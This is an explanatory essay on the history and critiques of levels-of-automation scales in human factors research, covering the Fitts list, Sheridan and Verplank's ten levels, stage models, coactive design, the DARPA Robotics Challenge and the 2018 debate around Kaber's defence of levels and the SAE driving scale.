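# The debate over levels of automation in human factors research, and what it implies for AI agents

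## What a level of automation is

A level of automation is a rank on an ordered scale of how much of a task a machine does and how much a person does. The usual scale runs from the person doing everything to the machine deciding and acting alone. These scales come from human factors research, which studies how people work with equipment and how to design it for them. Researchers in the field have used levels since 1978 to describe cockpits, control rooms, cars and robots, and developers have recently borrowed the idea for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Some researchers argue that the scales mislead designers, while others think they are worth keeping but need revision.

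Automation was hard to define even before anyone tried to divide it into levels. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) starts with a 1956 definition, the replacement of people by machines or the use of machines to control machines. Many others followed, each tied to a particular system, until Charles Billings offered one in 1991 that most of the field accepted: a process that controls a function or task without human intervention. Under that definition a task is either automated or not, but a pilot may fly by hand, engage the autopilot for short periods, or let the autopilot and flight management computer control the aircraft for hours. Gawron reports that some aircraft operators recognise exactly those three levels.

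### The Fitts list

Before researchers described automation in levels, they studied function allocation, which means deciding which parts of a job go to the person and which to the machine. This research began in 1951 with a report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. One chapter listed eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. De Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint the full list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*.

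In six of the statements, people appeared better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns in either, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from cases to a rule), and exercising judgment. In the other five, machines appeared better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (from a rule to a case, including calculation), and doing many things at once.

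Read literally, the list is a procedure for assigning each function to whichever side does it better. In air traffic control, the machine would calculate where two aircraft will be in five minutes, and the controller would decide what to do about a pilot who sounds confused. Many engineers treated the list as a rulebook, but Fitts and his colleagues were more careful. They warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would one day build, and the entry on long-term storage of information shows that they were right. They also recognised that cost, training and the need to maintain human skills might affect the choice.

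Critics have pointed out that the Fitts list does not account for fatigue, job satisfaction or changing circumstances, or for tasks that humans and machines do equally well or that neither does well. The most important complaint for the history of levels is that the list, read literally, assigns each function permanently to either the human or the machine. De Winter and Dodou quote the engineer William Rouse, who asked in 1994 why anyone should allocate tasks so strictly when in many situations either the human or the computer could do the work acceptably.

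They defend the list as a scientific theory meant to explain the allocation decisions engineers have already made, not to guide new ones. That position is coherent, but practitioners have used the list to make new decisions. The same article cites a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions in which the Fitts list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions.

### The ten levels of 1978

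The first well-known scale came out of work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles, particularly the vehicles' arms and sensors. A teleoperator is a machine that extends a person's reach into a place where they would rather not be. An operator can steer the arm movement by movement, or can let a computer do parts of the job, watch, and step in when something looks wrong. Engineers call the second arrangement supervisory control.

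The two engineers wanted a way to lay out the wide range of designs between steering by hand and leaving the robot to work on its own. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they meant the scale to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and they never intended it as guidance for system design.

Most readers know the ten levels in a shortened form that Sheridan published with two colleagues in 2000 and that Gawron reproduces. In slightly plainer words:

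1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes all decisions and takes all actions.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then carries out its suggestion.
7. The computer acts automatically and always informs the person afterwards.
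8. The computer acts automatically and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts automatically and informs the person only if its own program selects that.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The scale measures different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 differ in the number of options the operator sees, Levels 5 and 6 in permission, and Levels 7 to 9 in what the operator learns after the event. The scale therefore only puts the levels in order. Level 8 is not twice as automated as Level 4, and nobody has shown that the step from 5 to 6 is the same size as the step from 8 to 9.

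Level 6 is the easiest to misread. Suppose a robot arm on the sea floor has to remove a nut from a bolt. The computer works out several ways to grip the nut, picks an approach from the left, shows the plan on the operator's screen and starts a ten-second countdown. If the operator presses a stop button, the arm stays where it is. Otherwise the arm moves when the countdown ends, whether the operator read the plan and liked it or was busy with another screen and never saw it, because no response counts as consent.

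At Level 5, the arm would stay parked if the operator didn't respond, because it needs approval to move. At Level 7, the arm would move immediately and the system would tell the operator afterwards. The practical difference between Levels 6 and 7 therefore depends on the length of the countdown. Ten seconds is probably enough to judge a grip on a nut, but half a second is too short, so a system with a half-second veto is only nominally at Level 6.

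The original table of 1978 brought out the operator's side of this much better than the short list does. It ran to three pages, and it had separate columns for the functions of the human and the functions of the computer. Laid out in that spirit, the nut job at Level 6 looks like this:

| Step | Operator | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Find options | No part | Works out possible grips |
| Choose | No part | Selects one grip |
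| Announce | Reads the plan | Displays the plan and starts the countdown |
| Permit | Vetoes, or lets the time run out | Cancels the movement on a veto |
| Act | Watches | Moves the arm |

The shortened version dropped the columns and kept one line per level, which made the scale easy to print and remember. But it also made Level 6 look like just an amount of machine authority, a little more than Level 5 and a little less than Level 7. The two columns show that Level 6 also requires a person to notice a plan, understand it and judge it before a deadline. Someone who has seen only the short list can easily conclude that each step up simply reduces the operator's work.

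Not all researchers have used ten levels. Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of automation"), reports that his group's research in the 1990s found an important level missing between 6 and 7, and he adds it as Level 6.5. There is room for a level there because a machine could announce an action beforehand, as at Level 6, but give the operator no chance to stop it, as at Level 7. Endsley and Kiris used only five levels in 1995, which Gawron summarises as no automation, decision support, "consensual" artificial intelligence (the system decides and acts if the person concurs), "monitored" artificial intelligence (the person can only veto) and full automation. The third and fourth of these correspond closely to Levels 5 and 6 of the longer scale, so a level number means little unless the reader knows which scale it comes from.

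### Stages, and a second way to divide the task

A ten-point scale of this kind grades one decision: who finds the options, who picks, who starts the action. Much of what machines do for people comes earlier than that. A sonar display decides nothing, yet it does work that a lookout once did. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by dividing a task into four stages. A stage of automation is the part of the task that the machine takes on:

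- Information acquisition is the sensing and gathering of data.
- Information analysis is working out what the data mean, including what is likely to happen next.
- Decision and action selection is choosing what to do.
- Action implementation is doing it.

Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can be automated to a different degree at each stage. The model kept the ten levels but gave them a narrower role. The table in the 2000 paper is headed "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection", which is only the third stage.

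Suppose an undersea vehicle has to find and recover a lost instrument. A computer directs its sonar and cameras across the sea floor without input from the operator, so acquisition is fully automatic. For analysis, the computer marks objects that might be the instrument and the operator confirms or rejects each one, so that stage is somewhere in the middle. Once the operator has confirmed a find, the computer offers three ways to grip it and lets the operator choose, which is Level 3 on the decision scale. The operator then moves the arm with a joystick, so implementation is manual. The vehicle has no single level of automation, and an average of the four levels would not describe any of the stages.

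Researchers still need an overall ranking to compare whole systems, so they use the degree of automation. This combined rank rises when automation covers later stages or reaches a higher level within a stage. If the designers replace the joystick with a routine that carries out whichever grip the operator picks, the degree rises because one stage is more automated and the other three are unchanged. If they also let the computer choose the grip, the degree rises again.

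Some pairs of designs cannot be ranked by this definition. A design can be written as four numbers, one per stage, with higher numbers for more automation. The vehicle with the joystick might be (10, 5, 3, 1). A design with (10, 5, 3, 7) has a higher degree of automation because it is higher in one stage and equal in the rest. But (10, 9, 3, 1) has much more automated analysis, while (10, 5, 4, 1) has slightly more automated choice, which is a later stage. The definition does not specify how to weigh these differences against each other, so it gives only what mathematicians call a partial order. An experimenter who reports that performance changed with the degree of automation has either compared designs that can be ranked or made a judgment about how to rank the others.

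Mica Endsley and David Kaber had divided the task differently a year earlier, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Their four functions are monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it, and each can be assigned to the human, the computer or both. A level in this taxonomy is one way of assigning all four functions. Three choices for each function would allow 81 combinations, so any usable scale can include only some of them.

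The two schemes overlap, but each splits a stage that the other treats as one. The 2000 model divides perception into gathering information and interpreting it, while the 1999 taxonomy divides decision-making into generating options and choosing among them. The taxonomy also has an explicit place for work that the person and computer do jointly. Because each of its levels specifies who performs each function, it recovers some of what the short list of ten had lost.

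### Terms for the operator's side

The scales describe how work is divided between a person and a machine. Most of the research is about how that division affects the person, and three terms recur in it.

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening in a system, what it means and what comes next. The operator of the recovery vehicle has it if she knows where the arm is, understands that the rising force reading means the instrument has snagged, and expects the cable to go taut if the arm keeps pulling. She could know where the arm is and still miss the other two.

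Workload is how much of a person's attention and mental effort a task takes at a given moment. It can be too low as well as too high. According to Gawron's summary, Earl Wiener argued in 1987 that fully manual systems produce high workload and fatigue, while fully automatic ones produce boredom, complacency and a loss of skill.

An operator is out of the loop when she has lost track of an automated process and is slow to take over. If the arm has worked by itself for an hour and then stops halfway through a grip, she has to find out what the computer was attempting, how far it got and why it stopped before she can do anything useful. An operator who had been moving the arm by hand would already know this. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* presents intermediate levels as appealing because they might keep the operator involved enough to preserve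 her situation awareness and so avoid the problem, though experiments are needed to show whether they do.

### The two questions in dispute

The first dispute is over whether anyone can predict how moving a system from one level to another, or automating a later stage, will affect the operator's workload, situation awareness and ability to recover from a failure. The 2000 model depends heavily on such predictions, because Parasuraman and colleagues make the consequences for human performance their primary criterion for choosing types and levels of automation. Their secondary criteria include the automation's reliability and the costs of its decisions and actions. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a 2018 paper by Kaber, agree with him that the existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they write of a "frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions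 and what people observe in real life.

Researchers also disagree about whether levels help designers. Sheridan later said that the 1978 scale was not intended to guide design, but the model he helped to write in 2000 offered designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Critics reply that levels do not address the right design question, which is one of several objections that Kaber's paper discusses, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. A scale might predict operators' performance quite well in the laboratory and still be of little use to an engineer designing a control room. Another might have no predictive power but help a design team notice options it had overlooked.

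## The objection that levels ask the wrong design question

A designer using a scale of levels mainly decides how much of the task the machine should do. Some critics think this is the wrong place to start, whichever level she picks. In their view, an automated system's success depends mostly on how well the person and the machine work together, and she can learn little about that from the level.

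### How automation changes the work around it

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (2002), Sidney Dekker and David Woods make this argument in general terms. MABA-MABA is short for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for the Fitts list and its descendants. Dekker and Woods object to every method that works by substitution, in which the designer treats a job as a set of functions and moves some of them from the person to the machine.

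Substituting a machine for a person in one function only makes sense if the rest of the job stays the same. Dekker and Woods say that it doesn't, because automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Once the machine is running, the designer's list of functions describes a job that no longer exists, so a count of who does what can be correct on paper and still mislead the designer about the work. Dekker and Woods would rather the designer asked of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?"

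Suppose a sailor on an old wooden boat pumps out the bilge by hand every morning, until the owner fits an electric pump with a float switch that starts it whenever the water rises. On a Fitts list, pumping is an ideal task to automate, since it is dull and people can forget to do it. But the sailor could also tell from the morning pumping how fast the boat was leaking. Now a slowly opening plank can go unnoticed for weeks, until water comes in faster than the pump can remove it or the battery dies. To be safe, someone has to count how often the pump starts and know how many starts a day are normal. A Fitts list of the original work would not include this task, because it didn't exist before the pump was installed.

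The same thing happens on a larger scale in air traffic control. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* uses the term "substitution myth" for developers' assumption that a machine activity simply replaces a human one. It predicts that controllers in highly automated systems will move into supervisory control. *Human control of AI systems* divides a supervisor's role into five steps: planning the task, teaching the plan to the computer, monitoring the computer, intervening, and learning from the experience. A controller who separates aircraft by hand already plans and learns, but supervising a computer would also require her to put her plan into a form it can follow, check that it follows the plan, and decide when to override it.

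A tally of functions also depends on how finely the designer divides the job. Suppose a computer predicts the paths of two aircraft and compares them, and a controller judges whether the resulting warning matters. A designer who calls all this "conflict detection" counts one function, shared by the computer and the controller. Another designer divides the same work into four functions (predict the first path, predict the second, compare them, judge the warning) and concludes that the computer does three-quarters of the job.

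These points are a strong objection to using the Fitts list as a design procedure, and a weaker objection to levels. Level 6, which gives the operator limited time to veto, creates new work, and the operator's column in the original 1978 table had room for that work. But the columns cover only the transaction between operator and computer. Neither would have included the sailor's knowledge of the leak, because it was a by-product of pumping and nobody had thought of it as a function.

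The article by Dekker and Woods is five pages of conceptual argument. Such an argument can show that substitution is an unsafe assumption, but not how often the assumption fails or how much damage follows. It also leaves open whether automation changes people's work in regular ways. If it does, a scale of levels might still help a designer anticipate the changes.

### The Pentagon's advisers on levels of autonomy

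The critics also include people who wanted more automation. The US Department of Defense asked a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, to find new ways of using autonomy in military missions. The task force, which produced *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), thought the services were making too little use of proven functions such as automatic take-off and landing, path planning, and automatic return to base when a vehicle loses its radio link.

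The task force reviewed many studies that the department had funded on "levels of autonomy", the military's name for levels of automation in unmanned vehicles. It concluded that they were not particularly helpful in design, and in some ways harmful.

The task force objected in part that the studies graded the computer, when the services needed to get the collaboration between the computer and its operator or supervisor right. It said that programmes had then used the levels as a development roadmap, treating each step up as progress, and had ended up with vehicles that performed particular functions but lacked "overall resilient capability". *Human control of AI systems* describes a similar habit outside the military, where the Sheridan and Verplank scale still influences how organisations judge how advanced an artificial agent is.

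The task force also thought that levels misdescribe a mission. Levels imply that autonomous systems come in discrete grades of intelligence, and that a designer can build a class of vehicles to work at one grade from launch to recovery. For example, a surveillance drone might take off and follow its route automatically while an operator steers the camera by hand. Halfway through, the commander picks a new target and a team leader replans the route with help from a computer. Then the radio link fails and the drone flies home on its own. The drone has operated at several levels during one mission, and at two simultaneously while it followed its route and the operator steered the camera.

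The task force proposed replacing levels with a framework that has three views of a design. One view follows the chain of command, which the task force calls "cognitive echelons". A vehicle operator handles movement and sensors, a team leader plans missions and coordinates several vehicles, and a mission commander assesses the whole situation and manages contingencies. People or computers can perform or share each of these functions, and more autonomy at one echelon makes coordination with the others more important. Another view follows the mission through time, since the right division of work may change with the environment and with how fast someone has to respond. The task force said that most effort so far had gone into the routine parts of missions, such as following a planned route.

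The remaining view lists five trade-offs that designers make whether or not they notice:

| Trade-off | What the designer hopes to gain | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal results or resilience | More precise results in situations the designers understood | The system becomes brittle |
| Efficient or thorough planning | Balanced use of computing resources | The system locks into a wrong plan or struggles to revise it |
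| Central or distributed control | Actions that suit the right echelon | Coordination becomes expensive |
| Local or global view | A balance between the area covered and the detail | People get too much data and decide more slowly |
| Short-term or long-term goals | Risk management that suits the context and builds trust | Collaboration breaks down |

A brittle system works well in the conditions its designers expected and fails badly outside them. A route planner might find the shortest path past every known radar station and leave no fuel for a detour. That planner and a more cautious one could have the same rank on a scale of levels. The Defense Science Board blamed such hidden trade-offs for extra staff and training costs, and linked more autonomous platforms to new failure paths that had contributed to deaths from friendly fire.

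Some of this criticism does not apply to the more careful versions of the idea. The model that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000 already gives each stage of a task its own level, so it can describe a drone that flies itself while a person steers the camera. The task force also described autonomy as a continuum from complete human control to high-level supervision, which is still an ordering, though without separate levels. Its objection does hold against giving a whole vehicle one number for a whole mission.

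The task force also disagreed with Dekker and Woods about what designers should do. It wanted them to divide up functions more openly, through an "explicit allocation" of cognitive functions and responsibilities between human and computer for each phase and each echelon. Dekker and Woods want designers to stop allocating functions altogether, because they think it cannot deliver progress.

The advice had some effect on official language. The Defense Science Board shortened it in its briefing slides to "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy", and *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) presented the Board's definition of autonomy and its three-part framework as the starting point for the department's research. But the 2012 document offers as evidence the judgment of an expert panel that had read the studies and heard from the services. The panel did not compare programmes that used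 levels with similar programmes that did not, so it could not separate the harm done by levels from the harm done by rushed deployment, which it also blamed for many of the problems.

### What an allocation has to satisfy

Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett, two engineers who study flight decks, took a position between that of the Board and that of Dekker and Woods. They kept function allocation and asked what requirements a good allocation must satisfy. In *Modelling the Work of the Flightdeck*, Pritchett distinguishes four perspectives from which designers can start: the technology and how to build it, the needs of the human, what makes an effective team, and the work and how the whole team can do the mission better. A Fitts list compares humans with machines, so it covers little beyond the first two.

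*Requirements for Effective Function Allocation*, a 2014 review by Feigh and Pritchett, turned these concerns into five requirements. Each member of the team, human or machine, must be able to perform each of its functions individually and all of them together. The team must be able to make the allocation work with a reasonable amount of teamwork, and the allocation must suit the way the work changes over time. It should also result from deliberate decisions, rather than being whatever remains after engineers have automated what they can.

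Suppose an airliner is ten minutes from landing when the controller changes the runway. The autopilot can fly the new approach once it has the data, and the pilots can type the data in, so the allocation meets the first requirement. But the pilots have to type while also handling radio calls, doing the landing checks and watching what the autopilot does in the meantime. Each task is easy, but together they may be too much, which would fail the second requirement. If the autopilot reverts to another mode while one pilot is typing, the pilots need a way to notice and tell each other, which is teamwork. The fourth requirement exists because an allocation that was excellent for three hours of cruise might not work in the last ten minutes.

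Knowing the level of automation helps with very little of this. Two autopilots that act only with the pilots' approval would both be at Level 5 on the ten-level scale, even if one asked for approval during cruise and the other during the approach. Feigh and Pritchett were also concerned about mismatches between authority and responsibility. If a machine has the authority to act but the pilot remains responsible for the outcome, she has to monitor it closely enough to answer for what it does. A designer who moves from Level 5 to Level 6 may believe that removing the approval step has reduced the pilot's workload, but the pilot still has to check every action before the time to veto it runs out.

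A designer can still use levels under these requirements, but after choosing a level for each function, she must also test the result against all five. The requirements give her a reason to reject some allocations that look sensible on a scale of levels.

### What the defenders replied

In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan defends the 1978 scale by saying that he and Verplank never meant it to guide design, and that a taxonomy of levels can take many forms. This is a fair correction of the historical record, but it also supports most of the critics' case, because a scale meant only to show that automation has degrees gives little reason to choose one design over another.

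That defence isn't available for the model of 2000, which did offer engineers a basis for choosing what to automate. "A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" contains two other answers to the charge of dividing up tasks by list. It says that the model does not prescribe what to automate in a particular system. It also calls the model a simple guide and a starting point, and describes a loop in which designers pick a stage and a level, check the choice against the primary and secondary criteria, then adjust the level and repeat.

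This answers the charge that they wrote a rulebook. It answers less convincingly the criticism that levels direct attention to the wrong thing, because a starting point influences what comes after it. The paper was also somewhat prescriptive. It worked through future air traffic control as an example and recommended upper and lower limits on automation for each stage.

Their better answer is that they had never believed in substitution. Near its start, the 2000 paper accepts that automation changes human activity instead of simply replacing it, often in ways its designers did not foresee, and that it requires new coordination from the operator. The main criteria in the loop are about those changes: workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. A designer who seriously applied the loop to the bilge pump would at least have to ask what the sailor would stop noticing. On this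 point, Dekker and Woods were unfair to treat the model as one more Fitts list.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to their critics in 2008, in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*. Dekker and Erik Hollnagel had widened the argument in 2004 by claiming that notions such as situation awareness were "folk models", everyday labels that sound like explanations but that no experiment could prove wrong. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens cited a large body of experiments and argued that such constructs are distinct from performance and that experiments can falsify claims about them. Researchers can measure workload, for example, through behaviour, through physiology and by asking people. They also said that Dekker and Woods had caricatured their framework and made factual and conceptual errors in describing it.

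The 2008 reply defends something the model needs, because a designer couldn't apply the model's main criteria if nobody could measure situation awareness. But showing that the criteria are measurable doesn't show that the level of automation is the right thing to adjust when the measurements are bad. Suppose a test shows that operators lose track of what an automated system is doing. Within the model, the obvious remedy is to lower the level and give them back some of the work. A designer could also leave the level alone and show the operators what the machine is about to do, or let them correct one part of its plan. The 2000 model doesn't rule out these remedies, and a good designer would think of them anyway, but the model doesn't lead her to them.

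The replies deal well with the claim that levels rest on a naive theory of substitution or on unscientific constructs. They do not answer the narrower complaint that a level poorly describes what a designer most needs to get right. *Integrated System Design* makes that complaint in moderate terms. It says that, given what the automation can do, the primary question is how to support the interaction that people and machines will need to make use of it. It adds that a few fixed schemes for dividing the work would inevitably cover only the events that designers had anticipated.

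### Designing for interdependence

Critics who say that levels direct attention to the wrong thing should offer designers another place to start. *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools*, a 2018 paper by Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich and one of the replies to Kaber, proposes one. It builds on coactive design, a method Johnson and colleagues described in 2014. The method starts from interdependence, the ways a person and a machine rely on each other while doing a task together. Some interdependence is unavoidable, as when an operator can see only through the robot's camera, and some is optional, as when the robot could manage alone but would do better with a hint.

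Wherever one party relies on the other, the designer considers three properties. Observability means each party can see the relevant parts of what the other is doing, knows and intends. Predictability means each acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it. Directability means each can influence what the other does. All three apply in both directions, so the robot may need to know what its operator is attempting, just as the operator needs to know about the robot.

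Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich use the example of planning footsteps for a humanoid robot. Such a robot might have to cross a pile of tilted concrete blocks in twelve steps, with its operator in another building.

A design team that thinks in levels goes through the options in order. At Level 1, the operator places all twelve steps by hand. At Level 4, the computer suggests one sequence of steps. At Level 5, it also carries out that sequence if the operator approves, and at Level 6, it does so unless she vetoes it in time. The team is worried about falls, so it chooses Level 5. The engineers write a planner, display the steps on a screen and add an approval button.

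On the first run, the planner puts the seventh step on the edge of a loose block. The operator can see on the camera that the block is loose, but the planner has data only on its shape. She can approve a sequence that will probably end in a fall, reject it and hope the next one is different, or drop to Level 1 and place all twelve steps herself, including the eleven that the planner had placed well. Choosing Level 5 settled who must approve the walk, but not what she should see before approving it or what she can do about a plan that is nearly right.

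An interdependence table starts from the capacities that the task requires. For each one, the team rates how well each party could do it as the main performer and how much the other could help. A performer may be fully capable, capable but not completely reliable, able to contribute only with assistance, or unable to do it at all. A supporter's help may be impossible, useful or essential. Johnson and colleagues mark the ratings with colours. In words, a simple table for the twelve steps might look like this:

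| Capacity | Robot performs, operator supports | Operator performs, robot supports | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the blocks | Robot is capable but leaves gaps; operator can spot them | Operator cannot do it without the robot's scan | Scan and camera image in one view |
| Judge which blocks will hold | Robot is unreliable; operator's help is useful | Operator is mostly reliable; robot can flag steep surfaces | A way to mark a block as forbidden |
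| Place the steps | Robot is fast but sometimes wrong; operator can correct it | Operator is slow; robot can check that each step is within reach | A way to move one step and keep the others |
| Keep balance | Robot is capable; operator cannot help | Operator cannot do it | Robot keeps to the steps on the screen |

The last column contains the design work. Showing the scan and the camera image together makes the robot's knowledge observable, so the operator can notice that the robot has not detected that the block is loose. Letting her mark a block or move a step makes the robot directable. The robot is predictable enough for her to rely on the display if it follows the steps on the screen and leaves the other eleven unchanged when she moves one. When the planner next places a step on the loose block, she moves that step a few centimetres and tells the robot to walk.

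This system is hard to assign to a level. The computer chose eleven steps and the operator chose one, the robot checked whether her choice was within reach, and she approved the whole sequence. The team could call it Level 5 with editing. The table also shows more than one route through the task. If the scanner fails on a dark surface, the operator can place a few steps from the camera image and hand the rest back to the planner. The team has already worked out what she will need to do this.

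A defender of levels could say that the first team was careless. Endsley and Kaber's 1999 taxonomy lets a human and a computer share the job of generating options, so a team using it could have arrived at editable footsteps. But the table gives the team more help, because it requires them to write down what each party contributes and what each needs from the other, while the taxonomy has only the single entry "shared".

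Some of the objections that the table's supporters make to lists also apply to the table. Somebody still has to divide the task into rows, and an interdependence table could also omit a by-product such as the sailor's knowledge of the leak. The ratings are the designers' own estimates. The method also becomes laborious as teams grow. With two parties and two possible performers, each row needs four ratings. With five parties who each take a turn as performer while the other four support, each row needs twenty-five, so a task with forty rows would need a thousand. A single level number is cruder but takes much less work to agree on.

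### Evidence that the method works

The best-known evidence for coactive design comes from the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency ran between 2012 and 2015 to encourage robots that could help after disasters. Johnson was part of the team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), which used coactive design to develop its operator interface. The competition suited the method because operators worked out of sight of the robot, over a communication link that the organisers deliberately degraded, so they could neither control every joint nor leave the robot to work entirely on its own.

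In 2013, IHMC won the virtual round, in which every team controlled the same simulated robot, and came second with a real robot in the trials that December. The 2015 finals had eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting through a wall, crossing rubble and climbing stairs. IHMC's robot completed all eight and finished second among 23 teams. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, also completed all eight and was about six minutes faster.

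Three high places in a row are unlikely to be luck, and the results show that a capable team can use the method on a difficult problem under time pressure. They are much weaker evidence that the method caused the success. IHMC also had strong researchers in two-legged walking, and a robot that falls less often scores better with any interface. Hardware mattered too, since KAIST's robot could kneel and roll on wheels where others had to walk. Some of these differences shrink if IHMC is compared only with the other finalists that used the Atlas robot, all of which finished behind it. But the teams still differed in software, operators and amount of practice, and nobody assigned their design methods at random.

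The reports of the method's success come from the people who invented it. A fairer test would give the same robot and task to several comparable design teams, half working from levels and half from interdependence tables. Outside operators would then try the results, including on failures that neither group had planned for. Using outsiders would matter because IHMC's operators had helped build the robot's software and already knew what the planner tended to get wrong, which an ordinary operator would have to learn from the screen.

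## Kaber's defence of levels and the 2018 replies

By 2018, critics and defenders of levels had been answering each other for more than fifteen years, often in separate journals and years apart. That March, the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published both sides in one special issue. David Kaber, who had worked with Endsley on the 1999 taxonomy of four functions, wrote the lead article. About a dozen researchers or teams replied, including the inventors of coactive design. Kaber defended levels but accepted much of the evidence against them, so the disagreement was mostly about what should follow from it.

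### What Kaber conceded and what he defended

Kaber's main concession was that experiments disagree about how operators respond as the level of automation rises. A designer therefore could not predict from the level alone how operators would respond. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning also credit him with accepting that the results depend on more than how people process information, and with opening the subject to ideas such as teamwork and trust.

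He also criticised the scales themselves for their "presumptive aspects", a phrase from his article's subtitle. A scale is presumptive if it is based on assumptions about how people will respond to each level, rather than descriptive of how they did respond. Level 6 of the 1978 scale, for example, gives the operator a limited time to veto, on the assumption that she will use that time to read the plan.

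SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes a scale of driving automation. Canellas and Haga (2020) point out in *Unsafe At Any Level* that, under the scale's rules, the manufacturer assigns a system's level according to what it intends the system to do, and no measurement is required. So a carmaker could correctly label a system Level 3 before any driver had sat in the car.

Kaber still wanted to keep levels, which he called "handy". He argued that human factors researchers had nothing better to offer designers and should not discard levels before a replacement was ready. He also cited SAE's adoption of a scale as evidence that levels are useful. The adoption is evidence that engineers find levels convenient for sorting and naming products, but SAE claims little more than that. Its standard offers a classification to help people communicate and says it imposes no requirements.

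Kaber's remedy was to make the scales descriptive. He sums up the proposal in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019) as a need for accounts of how people respond to different levels, detailed enough to design from. For cars, each account would cover the driver's performance, workload and situation awareness, in normal driving and when something goes wrong.

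### Level 3 of the driving scale, rewritten

The SAE scale runs from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises at all times. At Level 3, "conditional automation", the car also monitors the road, within conditions its maker has set, and the driver has to take over when the car signals. According to EE World, Kaber wanted Level 3 to involve the driver more in navigating, monitoring the surroundings, and monitoring the system and intervening.

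Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling along a motorway at 30 metres a second when it detects roadworks that it cannot handle. It gives the driver ten seconds' warning, or 300 metres. The SAE definition settles what she must do in those 300 metres, but contains no evidence on whether drivers can do it. A descriptive entry for Level 3 would contain observations. Kaber's three outcomes and two conditions give the entry six parts, which for this car might hold measurements like these:

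| Outcome | While the car copes | When the car asks the driver to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Distance kept from other vehicles | Seconds until the driver has proper control |
| Workload | How busy or bored the driver feels | How much effort the takeover demands |
| Situation awareness | Whether she knows which vehicles are nearby | Whether she understands why the car asked |

Suppose the measurements showed that drivers who had been watching the road took proper control in four seconds, while drivers who had been reading took eleven. The first group would have 180 metres left before the roadworks, and the second would be 30 metres into them before they were ready. These measurements, unlike the definition alone, would give the designer a reason to lengthen the warning or to keep the driver watching the road, which is the direction Kaber took.

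In his version, the more monitoring the driver does, the more Level 3 resembles Level 2 and the less she gains from the extra automation. Canellas and Haga say engineers have known since the 1950s that people cannot monitor well for long. A scale that assigns the driver more monitoring would therefore be presumptive again unless somebody checked that drivers did it.

Filling in the scale would also take a great deal of data. Six parts for each of six levels make 36 entries for one kind of driver on one kind of road. Separate entries for day and night, dry and wet roads, and new and experienced drivers would bring the total to 288.

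### Rejecting levels without a replacement

Jamieson and Skraaning had spent twenty years studying complex process control in realistic simulators. They thought Kaber had described the failure accurately but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Finer-grained levels would need more data, and researchers have never had enough for the coarse ones. They quote a 1985 paper by Price, who observed that function allocation methods relied on large amounts of human performance data, calibrated to the conditions of each new design. Price thought such data did not exist and probably never would.

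Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more data would help. They borrowed Jordan's 1963 argument about function allocation, that when a discipline has worked hard and still reached a dead end, the likely cause is faulty concepts rather than missing facts. They saw no systematic flaw in the experiments' methods, so they mainly suspected the concepts. They also shared the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones. A complex system's behaviour emerges from how its parts interact, so a more detailed account of who does what would still predict it poorly.

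This is a reasonable suspicion, but the history they offer for it is a little unfair. They speak of 65 years of imprecise predictions, counting from the Fitts list, but the first well-known scale of levels dates from 1978, and the model that put predictions about the operator at the centre of design dates from 2000. They also accept that levels may give useful predictions in simple work, which suggests the concepts are not faulty everywhere. Their case is strongest for complex work settings, where trained professionals do realistic tasks in a real plant, cockpit or control room, or in a faithful simulator. When they re-read the published experiments with such settings in mind, they found little support for the predictions.

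They were blunter about Kaber's argument that nothing better is ready, which they considered false and an obstacle to the search for alternatives. A navigator who discovers that her only chart puts the reefs in the wrong places should stop steering by it and go slowly while she measures the depth. Jamieson and Skraaning recommend something similar for designers. Researchers would build prototypes, test them with operators in realistic conditions, and draw design principles from the results.

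That argument works against Kaber's defence where people use levels to predict how operators will behave in a plant or a cockpit, because a wrong prediction there could be dangerous. It is weaker against using levels to list options at an early meeting. A team that sketches five possible designs from a scale and then tests all five loses little if the scale's predictions are wrong.

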